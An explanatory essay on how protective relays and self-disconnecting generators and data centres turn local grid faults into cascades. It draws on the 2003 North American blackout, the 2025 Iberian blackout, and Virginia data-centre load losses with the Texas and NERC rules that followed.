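At 4.05.55 pm a 138-kilovolt line that had been badly overloaded for about twenty minutes sagged into a tree and tripped. Its load moved to the remaining lines, and two seconds later a zone 3 relay tripped Sammis–Star, responding to the overload as though it were a distant short circuit. The voltage at the Star end was about 91 per cent of normal and the current was about 120 per cent of FirstEnergy's rating, giving an apparent impedance of roughly 69 ohms. The flow of reactive power was almost ten times its level earlier in the day.

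Thirteen other important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped in a similar way over the next five minutes. Some of the relays responsible in Michigan were zone 2 relays set to reach far beyond their own lines and trip without deliberate delay. The Task Force called the long-reaching relays the common mode of failure that accelerated the spread. They were separate devices at different substations, but similar settings made them all trip under the same strain.

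By 4.10.39 pm Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could draw outside power only through Ontario, and 3,700 megawatts surged around Lake Erie to reach them. The surge lowered voltages and raised currents along its route, so more relays tripped, and generators disconnected themselves to avoid damage. By 4.13 pm at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

The Task Force estimated that without the long-reaching relays, each overloaded line might have lasted as long as twenty or thirty minutes before it sagged into something. The grid could probably have settled after each loss, giving people between fifteen minutes and an hour to act, though even detailed modelling could not establish the exact delay. FirstEnergy's operators had also made little use of the previous hour, although by 4.06 pm they knew that something was wrong.

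Other relay trips helped to contain the blackout. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 285 and 333 kilometres long, had a high impedance, so their zone 1 settings had a long reach. The surge tripped both lines at once. Together with later trips, this separated the failing north-east from the grid to the south and west, which mostly kept its power. Nobody had planned that boundary. Engineers had chosen the relay settings mainly to protect individual lines and machines, so the settings were not coordinated to limit a cascade.

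### Hidden failures and the multiplication of trips

The Sammis–Star relay had an unsuitable setting but no defect. In the 1990s the engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp drew attention to hidden failures, which are lasting defects that have no effect until another event on the grid, and then make a relay disconnect equipment wrongly. For example, the zone 3 timer on line A might have a contact stuck closed. The line carries its normal load for years because the apparent impedance stays outside the zone. When a fault occurs on line B, the relay trips A at the same moment as B's own relay trips B. In the process plants described earlier, a hidden fault usually kept a device from tripping, but here it causes an extra trip when the grid has just lost a line.

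Ian Dobson and colleagues model cascades as branching processes, which mathematicians also use for family trees and epidemics. Suppose each trip causes m further trips on average. One initial trip leads to m trips in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

Hidden failures contribute to m. If each trip puts eight nearby relays under strain and each has a 2 per cent chance of tripping wrongly, m is 0.16 and the expected total is about 1.2 trips. If heavy loading on the grid raises that chance to 10 per cent, m is 0.8 and the expected total is five trips, and if m reaches 0.9, the expected total is ten. When m is 1 or above, the formula no longer gives a finite answer, and a cascade can keep growing until the grid runs out of lines or breaks apart.

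The total number of trips also varies widely around the average. If the number of further trips each trip causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events, then with an m of 0.8 about 45 per cent of disturbances end with the first trip. The standard deviation of the total is ten, twice the average. A utility could therefore see many small disturbances and conclude that its grid was robust, even though the same m would occasionally produce a very large one.

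This affects how much harm a spurious trip does. The owner of a line may consider only the loss of that line for an hour, but when m is 0.8 the trip removes five lines on average, and four of them may belong to other companies. On a hot afternoon, a relay setting that does its owner little harm on a quiet day can harm everyone who uses the grid. Thorp and other engineers later proposed changing the rule with the state of the grid, so that any one of three relays could trip a line in normal conditions but two would have to signal a trip when the grid was under stress.

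The model leaves out most of the physics. It doesn't represent how load shifts from a failed line to particular other lines, and m is unlikely to stay constant during a cascade. On 14 August the first three main lines took 36 minutes to fail, while most of the later losses came within about three minutes. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), which draws on outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, argues that a rough estimate of cascading is better than leaving it out, because detailed models need data and computing power that are often lacking. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to several kinds of loss at once, so that a known number of line outages can help to estimate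 how much demand goes unserved.

### The rule on relay settings

In February 2004 NERC told transmission owners to check their zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The Task Force wanted the review to include important lower-voltage lines and any zone 2 relays that owners had set to behave like zone 3. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on their largest lines. This removes the risk that zone 3 relays will trip a line because of high load, but it also removes a backup for when a breaker fails to open.

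The eventual rule keeps the backup protection but limits its sensitivity. NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) requires owners to set relays so that they don't limit how much power a line can carry but still protect the grid against all faults. Owners can comply in thirteen ways. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, and owners must check this at 85 per cent of normal voltage.

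If line A is rated at 1,000 MVA, that test corresponds to an apparent impedance of about 67 ohms, so the 80-ohm reach would fail. Cutting the reach to 67 ohms would keep the line in service at 1,300 MVA and 90 per cent voltage, but would leave about the last 11 kilometres of line B without backup from A's relay. Engineers can often avoid losing this backup by using relays that also measure the angle between voltage and current, because they can then narrow the zone at the angles typical of load and keep it long at those typical of faults.

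A relay that met the first test would have tolerated the load on Sammis–Star if FirstEnergy's rating of 1,310 MVA was right. But MISO, PJM and American Electric Power were using a normal rating of 950 MVA for the line. The current was about 165 per cent of that rating, so a relay set at the test's limit could still have tripped. The rule therefore depends on owners rating their lines consistently, and the Task Force found that they did not.

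The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American regulator, approved the standard on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* states that, in the same order, FERC told NERC to develop a further standard for power swings from which the grid would recover if relays did not trip.

### How often relays still get it wrong

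Grid companies report each misoperation, a case in which a protection system trips when it shouldn't or fails to trip when it should. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, unnecessary trips are by far the largest category, and most misoperations involve systems that protect lines. The laboratory also notes that misoperations have made most cascading outages worse.

NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, tracks a misoperation rate for each region. The rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 per cent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach,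 and Collaboration* puts the rate for a central region at nearly 6 per cent in 2024, its lowest in six years, and projects a similar figure for 2025.

These rates are a poor guide to the chance of another cascade because every wrong trip counts as one misoperation, whether it happens on a mild night, when the grid may easily spare the line, or on a day like 14 August, when it could start a cascade. The grid's margin for error matters as much as the rate, and the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC found the grid reliable in 2025 but saw new risks reducing that margin. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of the year, with detailed accounts of events for protection engineers instead of another set of rates.

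## Generators that disconnect themselves: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, generators in Spain disconnected first, whereas most generators in the North American blackout of 2003 disconnected late, after relays had cut many of the lines around them. Spanish wind and solar plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Mainland Spain and Portugal, with more than 50 million people, lost power in about 90 seconds. At least eight people may have died from related causes, such as candle fires and exhaust fumes from portable generators.

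ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The panel called the blackout the first in Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections driven by rising voltage.

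### Why a generator has its own protection

High voltage can break down insulation, overheat a transformer and destroy the electronics in an inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current. A relay therefore disconnects the plant when the voltage passes a threshold, either immediately or after a delay. The plant's owner or the equipment's manufacturer usually chooses these settings. The owner loses some sales if the relay disconnects the plant unnecessarily, but could lose a transformer if it fails to act. A low threshold therefore looks prudent to an owner who, as with power lines, doesn't pay for the effect on the rest of the grid.

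Grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to a network, limit when generators may disconnect. Their ride-through rules require generators to stay connected during short disturbances, and specify how far and for how long the voltage may deviate from normal before they may disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts (kV), depending on when they entered service.

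Most European countries run their 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, which would leave a margin of at least 15 kV below those disconnection limits. Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV at times, under a rule that Digital Substation dates to 1998. A plant with a 435 kV limit could therefore disconnect lawfully at a voltage the operator was also allowed to use.

### How a departing generator raises the voltage

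Equipment raises the voltage around it when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that power lines do both. A line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs more as its current rises, so a lightly loaded line is a net producer and raises the voltage.

Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously to steady the voltage. Spanish rules instead had wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power proportional to their output. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) for each megawatt it generates. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses about 100 MVAr of absorption, even if the voltage is already too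 high.

When a plant trips, it immediately stops absorbing reactive power. The lines that carried its power also carry less current, so they absorb less too. Suppose three plants must stay connected until the voltage reaches 435 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 3 kV. The grid is at 432 kV. Plants B and C are set to trip at 435 and 438 kV, as the rules allow, but A's owner has set its relay to 432. A trips and the voltage rises to 435, so B trips. That raises the voltage to 438, so C trips. B and C followed the rules, but neither would have tripped if A's relay had been set correctly.

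### The half hour before the collapse

Two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid, preceded the blackout. The first lasted from 12.03 to 12.08 pm and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. In the second, from 12.19 to 12.22 pm, the Iberian grid swung against eastern Europe.

The Spanish and French operators followed a joint procedure for damping the oscillations. They reconnected lines in Spain, reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. These measures stopped the oscillations, but they also spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within Spain's limits.

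Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12.32 pm about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the panel's press briefing. Staff had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out by hand.

Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual, and most were in the centre and north, while the solar plants were concentrated in the south-west. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had scheduled a unit in Andalusia for the whole day, but it became unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that another unit replaced it overnight, but that Red Eléctrica concluded from its security checks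 that morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

### From the first trip to a dead grid

The sequence below comes mainly from Power Magazine's account of the final report.

| Time (pm) | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12.32.00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| Same minute | Small wind and solar units ramped down or disconnected | 208 MW |
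| Same minute | Local networks drew more power, partly because rooftop solar had tripped | 317 MW |
| 12.32.57 | A transformer near Granada tripped | 355 MW |
| 12.33.16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12.33.17 to 12.33.18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12.33.19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started | |
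| 12.33.21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped | |
| 12.33.24 | The direct-current link to France stopped | |
| About 12.33.30 | The grid was dead | 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal |

The Granada transformer tripped on high voltage when the grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, which would have been normal anywhere in Europe. This can happen if the relay measures voltage on the plant's side of the transformer. For example, if staff have changed a transformer's ratio from 400/220 kV to 400/230 kV to make up for an earlier dip, a grid voltage of 417.9 kV, 4.5 per cent above nominal, produces about 240 kV on the plant's side, 9 per cent above nominal. Automatic adjusters would eventually correct the ratio, but Albustami and Taha put the usual delay before each step at 30 to 120 seconds.

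The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so this trip probably removed more absorption than the 500-megawatt reduction in the previous minute had. The next plants disconnected nineteen seconds later. The last readings at one of the Badajoz substations were 434.0 kV on the connection from the plants and about 430 kV on the main conductors. The third group of trips began a second later. The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

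Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. As Spain lost generation, its frequency fell and its generators slipped behind those in France, until relays detected the slip and opened the alternating-current lines between the two countries. This isolated Spain and Portugal but protected the rest of the European grid, which carried on normally apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France. The direct-current link doesn't depend on the two grids being in step, and operators had earlier fixed its power to damp the oscillations, so it went on exporting power from Spain for three more seconds despite the severe shortage there.

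No generator in Portugal disconnected before 12.33.18 pm. Bialek points out that Portugal requires wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and argues that Spain brought its neighbour's grid down. But Portugal also kept its upper voltage limit at 420 kV and didn't have south-west Spain's concentration of solar plants, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of the voltage-control requirement.

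### Permitted, premature and unexplained trips

The panel found that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some relays were set to trip below the voltage at which their plants were allowed to disconnect. Others tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass, or responded to a voltage measured away from the point where the plant connected to the grid. The panel's slides also mention settings that were "not aligned with system needs", so correcting the violations might not be enough.

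Later in the cascade, the voltage passed 435 kV, and plants with that limit could lawfully disconnect. The voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's final report that the Spanish legal blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces. The European scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded no violation in Spain, even though high voltage had caused the blackout.

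For many trips, the investigators could not tell whether the plant had been right to disconnect. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that some trips in the third group followed the operation of overvoltage protection, but that the cause of most was unknown when the factual report came out. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* describes the same gap in knowledge after the final report. The small solar systems are even harder to assess because neither the national operator nor the local network companies could monitor most of them. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered data showing that rooftop systems tripped as the voltage on the main grid rose.

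Evidence was scarce partly because companies controlled it. The Spanish government's committee also relied on voluntary cooperation. It asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed outright, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). Some plants lacked suitable recording equipment, and others had recorders with incorrect settings.

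### Why cutting off customers did not help

When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The standard defence is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in stages, without an operator's approval, until demand matches what the remaining generators can supply.

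On 28 April, the Spanish and Portuguese schemes cut off industrial users, ordinary customers and pumps at hydroelectric plants. The frequency dropped to 48 hertz, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The panel concluded that the schemes had met their requirements.

But most customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raises the voltage. The lines that served those customers also carry less current and absorb less reactive power. The relays correctly detected the low frequency and responded appropriately to a shortage of generation. Their response also made overvoltage trips more likely, and every such trip deepened the shortage. Bialek includes this among the steps that led to further generator trips.

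Load shedding can fail to relieve the shortage, or even make it worse. Suppose a local circuit serves customers who use 10 megawatts and have rooftop solar producing 6. Disconnecting the circuit reduces demand on the grid by only 4 megawatts. If the rooftop solar is producing 12, the circuit is exporting 2 megawatts, and disconnecting it deepens the shortage. The panel recommends "reverse-power blocking", which prevents a relay from disconnecting a circuit that is supplying the grid.

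The shedding probably did not decide the outcome, since it began in the same second that Spain and Portugal started to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The panel wants future defence plans to respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as low frequency.

Some commentators blamed the blackout on too little inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, which slows any change in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) accepts that voltage started the cascade but argues that the later, frequency-driven stage deserves more attention because the grid's response then determines whether a local disturbance spreads.

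### Who was to blame

The government's committee reported in June 2025 that overvoltage had caused a chain reaction. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the committee found that Red Eléctrica's measures against the oscillations had helped to raise the voltage. The committee also pointed to the small number of conventional plants running. Its chair, the minister Sara Aagesen, faulted plants that were paid to control voltage but had not absorbed enough reactive power.

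Red Eléctrica denies that it failed. In its reading of the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) blames the blackout on the oscillations, incorrect disconnections and generators that did not control voltage as the rules required. It stresses that the panel did not list Red Eléctrica's scheduling of power plants as a cause, and that every analysis beforehand had shown the grid meeting the security criteria.

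The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association, Aelec, said that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage. There had been warnings. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas university in Madrid, describe voltage swings on 22 April that disconnected ten railway substations and a refinery in Cartagena.

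The two sides disagree about whether Spain had too few conventional plants running or those plants did too little. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They don't settle the argument, because that reserve depends on both the number of plants running and the performance of each.

The rules also required little of the conventional plants. A plant counted as providing voltage control if it met its target in nine of the twelve samples taken each hour. The procedure did not state how fast a plant had to respond, and there was no penalty for falling short. Several plants missed this target on the morning of 28 April, but Albustami and Taha note that the panel did not declare a breach. Samples taken five minutes apart would also reveal little about a collapse that took 90 seconds. Wind and solar plants were not legally allowed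 to control voltage, according to a statement from their trade associations that Strategic Energy published.

The panel found no single cause and left liability to national authorities, so its silence on Red Eléctrica's scheduling doesn't clear the company. The causes it listed include the manual reactors, which Red Eléctrica operated, and the high voltage limit, which Spanish regulation allowed. Both Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator had staff on the panel, though experts from Austria and Hungary led it. In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

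### Restarting a dead grid

Each plant owner's relay could disconnect its plant from the grid independently, but reconnection required coordination, which Red Eléctrica in Spain and REN, its Portuguese counterpart, directed. Most power stations need electricity to start their pumps and controls, so restoring a dead grid requires either power from a neighbouring grid or a black start, in which a station such as a hydroelectric plant starts without outside power. That station then supplies a small, isolated section of the grid, which operators enlarge and join to other sections.

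An island is fragile because its generation and demand must match at every moment. If its only station can produce 100 megawatts and is supplying 60, reconnecting a district that needs 50 will overload the station and may collapse the island. Rooftop solar systems that switch themselves back on can cause the opposite problem by pushing generation above demand.

Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco and then added black starts. Several of these failed, including attempts in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Telephone failures at generators and local network companies hampered coordination. Portugal restarted its grid from two of its own power stations and received power through a link with Spain at 6.36 pm. Its transmission grid was fully restored at 12.22 am, nearly twelve hours after the collapse,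 and Spain's was restored at about 4 am.

The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years, and at least a day's supply of power for communications that don't rely on public networks. In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and called on it to exercise more control over the stations responsible for restoring supply. The regulator also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

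### Changes since the blackout

Spain changed its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025 to let wind and solar plants take part. By late October 2026 Red Eléctrica had approved 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity for this, 5 of them in the previous three months. According to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*, that was 46 per cent of the 32.5 gigawatts that could provide the service. The regulator, the CNMC, found that Red Eléctrica was relying less on gas plants to deal with local grid constraints. The government, the CNMC and Red Eléctrica have between them adopted dozens of measures on voltage. Vélez (2026), in *Gobierno, CNMC y Red Eléctrica suman decenas de medidas*, sees the new rules as support for the view that the law had a gap when the grid collapsed.

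The panel's advice on protection settings is voluntary. The panel recommends that grid operators check that generators' thresholds match the requirements, and that they investigate every unexpected trip on ordinary days, before a bad setting can contribute to a cascade. It also recommends requiring small solar systems to ride through disturbances, switching reactors automatically, and lowering Spain's voltage ceiling to 420 kV. The lower ceiling would restore a margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators disconnect, without requiring any generator to withstand a higher voltage.

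Albustami and Taha have designed a tool that predicts which plants' relays would trip after a given event and searches for a fast way to prevent those trips. In simulations, including one that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' response time. The tool requires each relay's threshold, its delay and the place where it measures the voltage. Operators often lack these data, particularly for equipment on the plant's side of the transformer. If the data are too poor, the tool does not certify that a plant will stay connected.

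## Data centres that leave the grid together

Large electricity customers can also disconnect themselves, as the Spanish generators did, and many may do so at once. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia that were drawing roughly 1,500 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power without any grid company telling them to leave or cutting them off. A short circuit on one 230-kilovolt line had briefly lowered the voltage, and according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), the customers' own protection equipment responded by disconnecting them from the grid.

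### Three dips in a minute

Data centres put an uninterruptible power supply between the grid and their servers. In one common design, the supply switches the servers to a battery when the grid voltage drops and back to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. The battery is meant to last only through a short disturbance, or until a backup generator starts. Other sites use a flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

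Some data centres count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within one minute make the site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it to the grid. This rule suits a single building, since repeated dips may mean that a more serious disturbance will follow.

The dips in Virginia came from the line's automatic reclosing. A lightning arrester, which normally diverts surges to the ground, had failed and left a permanent fault, so every attempt to reclose the line caused another short circuit. Each end of the line was set to try three times. Only their first attempts happened at the same time, so the line short-circuited six times, including the original fault.

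| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration, milliseconds | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The voltage in the affected area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during each dip. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed disconnected for hours. A counter set to trigger at five dips in a minute would not have triggered, because no minute contained more than four.

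### One rule, many owners

This was a common-cause failure, although no device was broken. The breakers cleared every fault correctly, and the counters worked as their owners had set them. But the owners had chosen similar rules, and the same voltage dips reached all their sites.

Suppose fifty data centres use 30 MW each, and each has an unrelated defect that makes it leave the grid wrongly in one disturbance out of a hundred. The average loss is 15 MW per disturbance, and the chance that all fifty leave together is negligible. Now suppose the defects are gone, but every site switches to backup after three voltage dips within a minute, and one disturbance in a hundred contains three such dips. The average loss is still 15 MW per disturbance, but now all fifty sites leave together and the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand at once. An owner who looked only at how often its own site switched to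 backup would see no difference.

Grid operators did not expect the loss, and NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted load losses of this kind. The utility knew how its breakers reclosed and the data centre owners knew how their counters worked, but investigators learned of the counting rule only by talking to the owners afterwards. Eight months later, NERC's slides *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) still listed telling the industry about the "3 strikes you're out" approach as a next step.

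Either the grid company or the data centres could have prevented most of the loss. NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they configure reclosing. Fewer reclosing attempts would cause fewer voltage dips, but would also leave some lines out of service after temporary faults, when another attempt would have restored them.

### Too much power, then too little

When 1,500 MW of demand disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers use. They speed up, which raises the frequency above the American standard of 60 hertz until their controls reduce output. The voltage also rises because, as in Spain, lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power.

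In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. Neither rise endangered the grid. A similar loss is harder to handle when demand is low, because, as Power Magazine points out, generators already at minimum output can't reduce it further.

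Reconnecting the load is a second hazard. By the time data-centre staff are ready to reconnect, grid operators may have turned down generators and switched off capacitors to match the lower demand. If 1,260 MW came back at once, the grid would be short of both real and reactive power. Frequency and voltage would fall, and the voltage might fall far enough to count as another dip. The reconnection in 2024 caused no significant trouble, but NERC recommends that operators agree with large customers on limits to how fast they reconnect.

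A site that returns to the grid within a second or two of a dip should restore its load quickly, because the generators have hardly had time to adjust, whereas one that returns after an hour should do so gradually. Rules about how fast a site restores its load therefore have to account for how long it has been off the grid.

### The second wave in July 2026

Data centres in the same area again dropped about 1,500 MW of load on 17 February 2025. A much larger event followed at 7.56 am on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load left the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused a further 1,099 MW to leave. Total demand in PJM's region fell 3.8 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two losses add up to slightly more than this fall, so the figures are approximate.

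The second wave makes this a small cascade. In 2024 the sites had responded to the same faulty line, but this time some disconnected because others had. The mechanism resembles the Iberian one, except that customers disconnected instead of generators. The cascade stopped after two waves, and operators brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within its limit in nine minutes.

The chair of PJM's operating committee said that data centres were "disconnecting too early". In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) attributes the transfer to the data centres' probable failure to ride through the voltage disturbance, which is a broader problem than counting. PJM's preliminary account describes a single fault, after which the first sites disconnected immediately, so banning counters might not have kept them connected.

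The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has recorded many such losses since October 2022. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), ERCOT says its studies show a risk of cascading outages if more than 3,200 MW of computational load in one area is liable to trip on low voltage. The July transfer in Virginia was larger than that, but PJM is part of the much bigger eastern grid, which can absorb a larger loss than the separate Texas grid.

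Developers had asked ERCOT to study connections for more than 375,000 MW of computational load by 2030, over four times the highest demand on the Texas grid. ERCOT concedes that nobody knows how much of this developers will build, but 3,200 MW is less than 1 per cent of the amount requested.

### Power to disconnect, and a duty to stay

Texas first gave its grid companies more power to disconnect large customers. *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to have a way to cut off customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. Any necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. Utilities can then shed load when power runs short. Certain critical industrial and gas sites are exempt.

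The law also covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the emergency services available in its market, it can have the utility order these sites to run their generators or cut their demand. A separate programme pays large customers to reduce demand and gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

Utility Dive quotes Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG as saying the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of Texan households lost power in a freeze while nearby industrial sites kept running. The authority to disconnect data centres helps when generation is short, but not when they have just disconnected themselves and there is too much generation.

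For that problem ERCOT wrote a ride-through rule for large computational loads, similar in purpose to the duties that grid codes place on generators. The state's Public Utility Commission approved it on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the minimum times for which a site must stay connected at low voltage:

| Voltage, share of normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
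| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep voltage dip, a site may draw less power from the grid, but it must generally return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage's recovery. Every dip in Virginia in 2024 lasted less than 0.07 seconds, so a site under this rule would have had to ride through each one.

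The rule also bans a site from switching to backup solely because of the number of dips, if it must ride through each one individually. If equipment can't work without a dip counter, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds; the Virginia line produced six dips in 82 seconds.

Some utilities have set their own ride-through requirements. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, requires large customers to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power requires them to withstand at least two consecutive voltage excursions, a minimum that would not have been enough in 2024.

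A Texas site that breaks the rule has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. If the site poses an imminent risk, ERCOT may disconnect it until the owner shows that it can comply. Disconnection helps because ERCOT can plan around a load that it knows is absent.

### The owners' objections

Data-centre owners set their protection to keep servers running and undamaged, and they bear the loss if that protection fails. They argue that the new duties are expensive. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, told Webb (*Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, 2026) that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100 MW site. The estimate comes from a group that opposed the rule, and the cost presumably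 depends on whether a site needs new settings or new equipment.

The council wanted ERCOT to study whether new power lines and generators could solve the problem instead. ERCOT replied that its studies had found transmission upgrades could not fully remove the risk.

The objectors also disputed ERCOT's authority. Texas law lists the kinds of company that must follow ERCOT's reliability rules, and retail customers are not on the list. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large users, concluded that ERCOT could only offer these customers guidance and that binding requirements should come from local utilities. It also said ERCOT lacked the expertise to regulate what happens inside a customer's plant.

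ERCOT answered that the law separately makes it responsible for the reliability of the whole grid, and that it already regulates other parties not on the list. It admitted that owners will always know their own facilities better, but argued that the entire grid shares one frequency, so one utility's lenient rule could endanger every other utility's customers. This last argument is strong, and the counters are an example, since each owner's setting was reasonable for its own building. The argument shows that Texas needs a common rule, but not that ERCOT should set it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, thought the Public Utility Commission should have done so.

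Owners won concessions. According to ERCOT's comments from March 2026, the coalition had asked for the voltage rule to apply only to computing equipment or to 70 per cent of a site's load. The final rule covers the whole site but lets cooling equipment trip when the voltage falls below 35 per cent. It also exempts sites that were operating, or had approval to draw power, by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed agreements and committed money by then. The sites behind ERCOT's earlier events are therefore largely exempt unless they make major changes. *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (ERCOT, 2026) warns that ERCOT may sometimes ask older sites to reduce their demand.

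### Rules for the rest of the country

Federal rules have moved more slowly because NERC's mandatory standards did not cover data centres. In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies a Level 2 alert recommending ways to handle large loads. The companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures. A stronger Level 3 alert followed on 4 May 2026, the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

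The second alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks grid companies to collect data centres' protection and backup-supply settings, test sites before they enter service, install fault recorders and set up communications with the owners. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice. The alert places no duties on data centres, so utilities still depend on connection agreements or owners' cooperation to get the settings.

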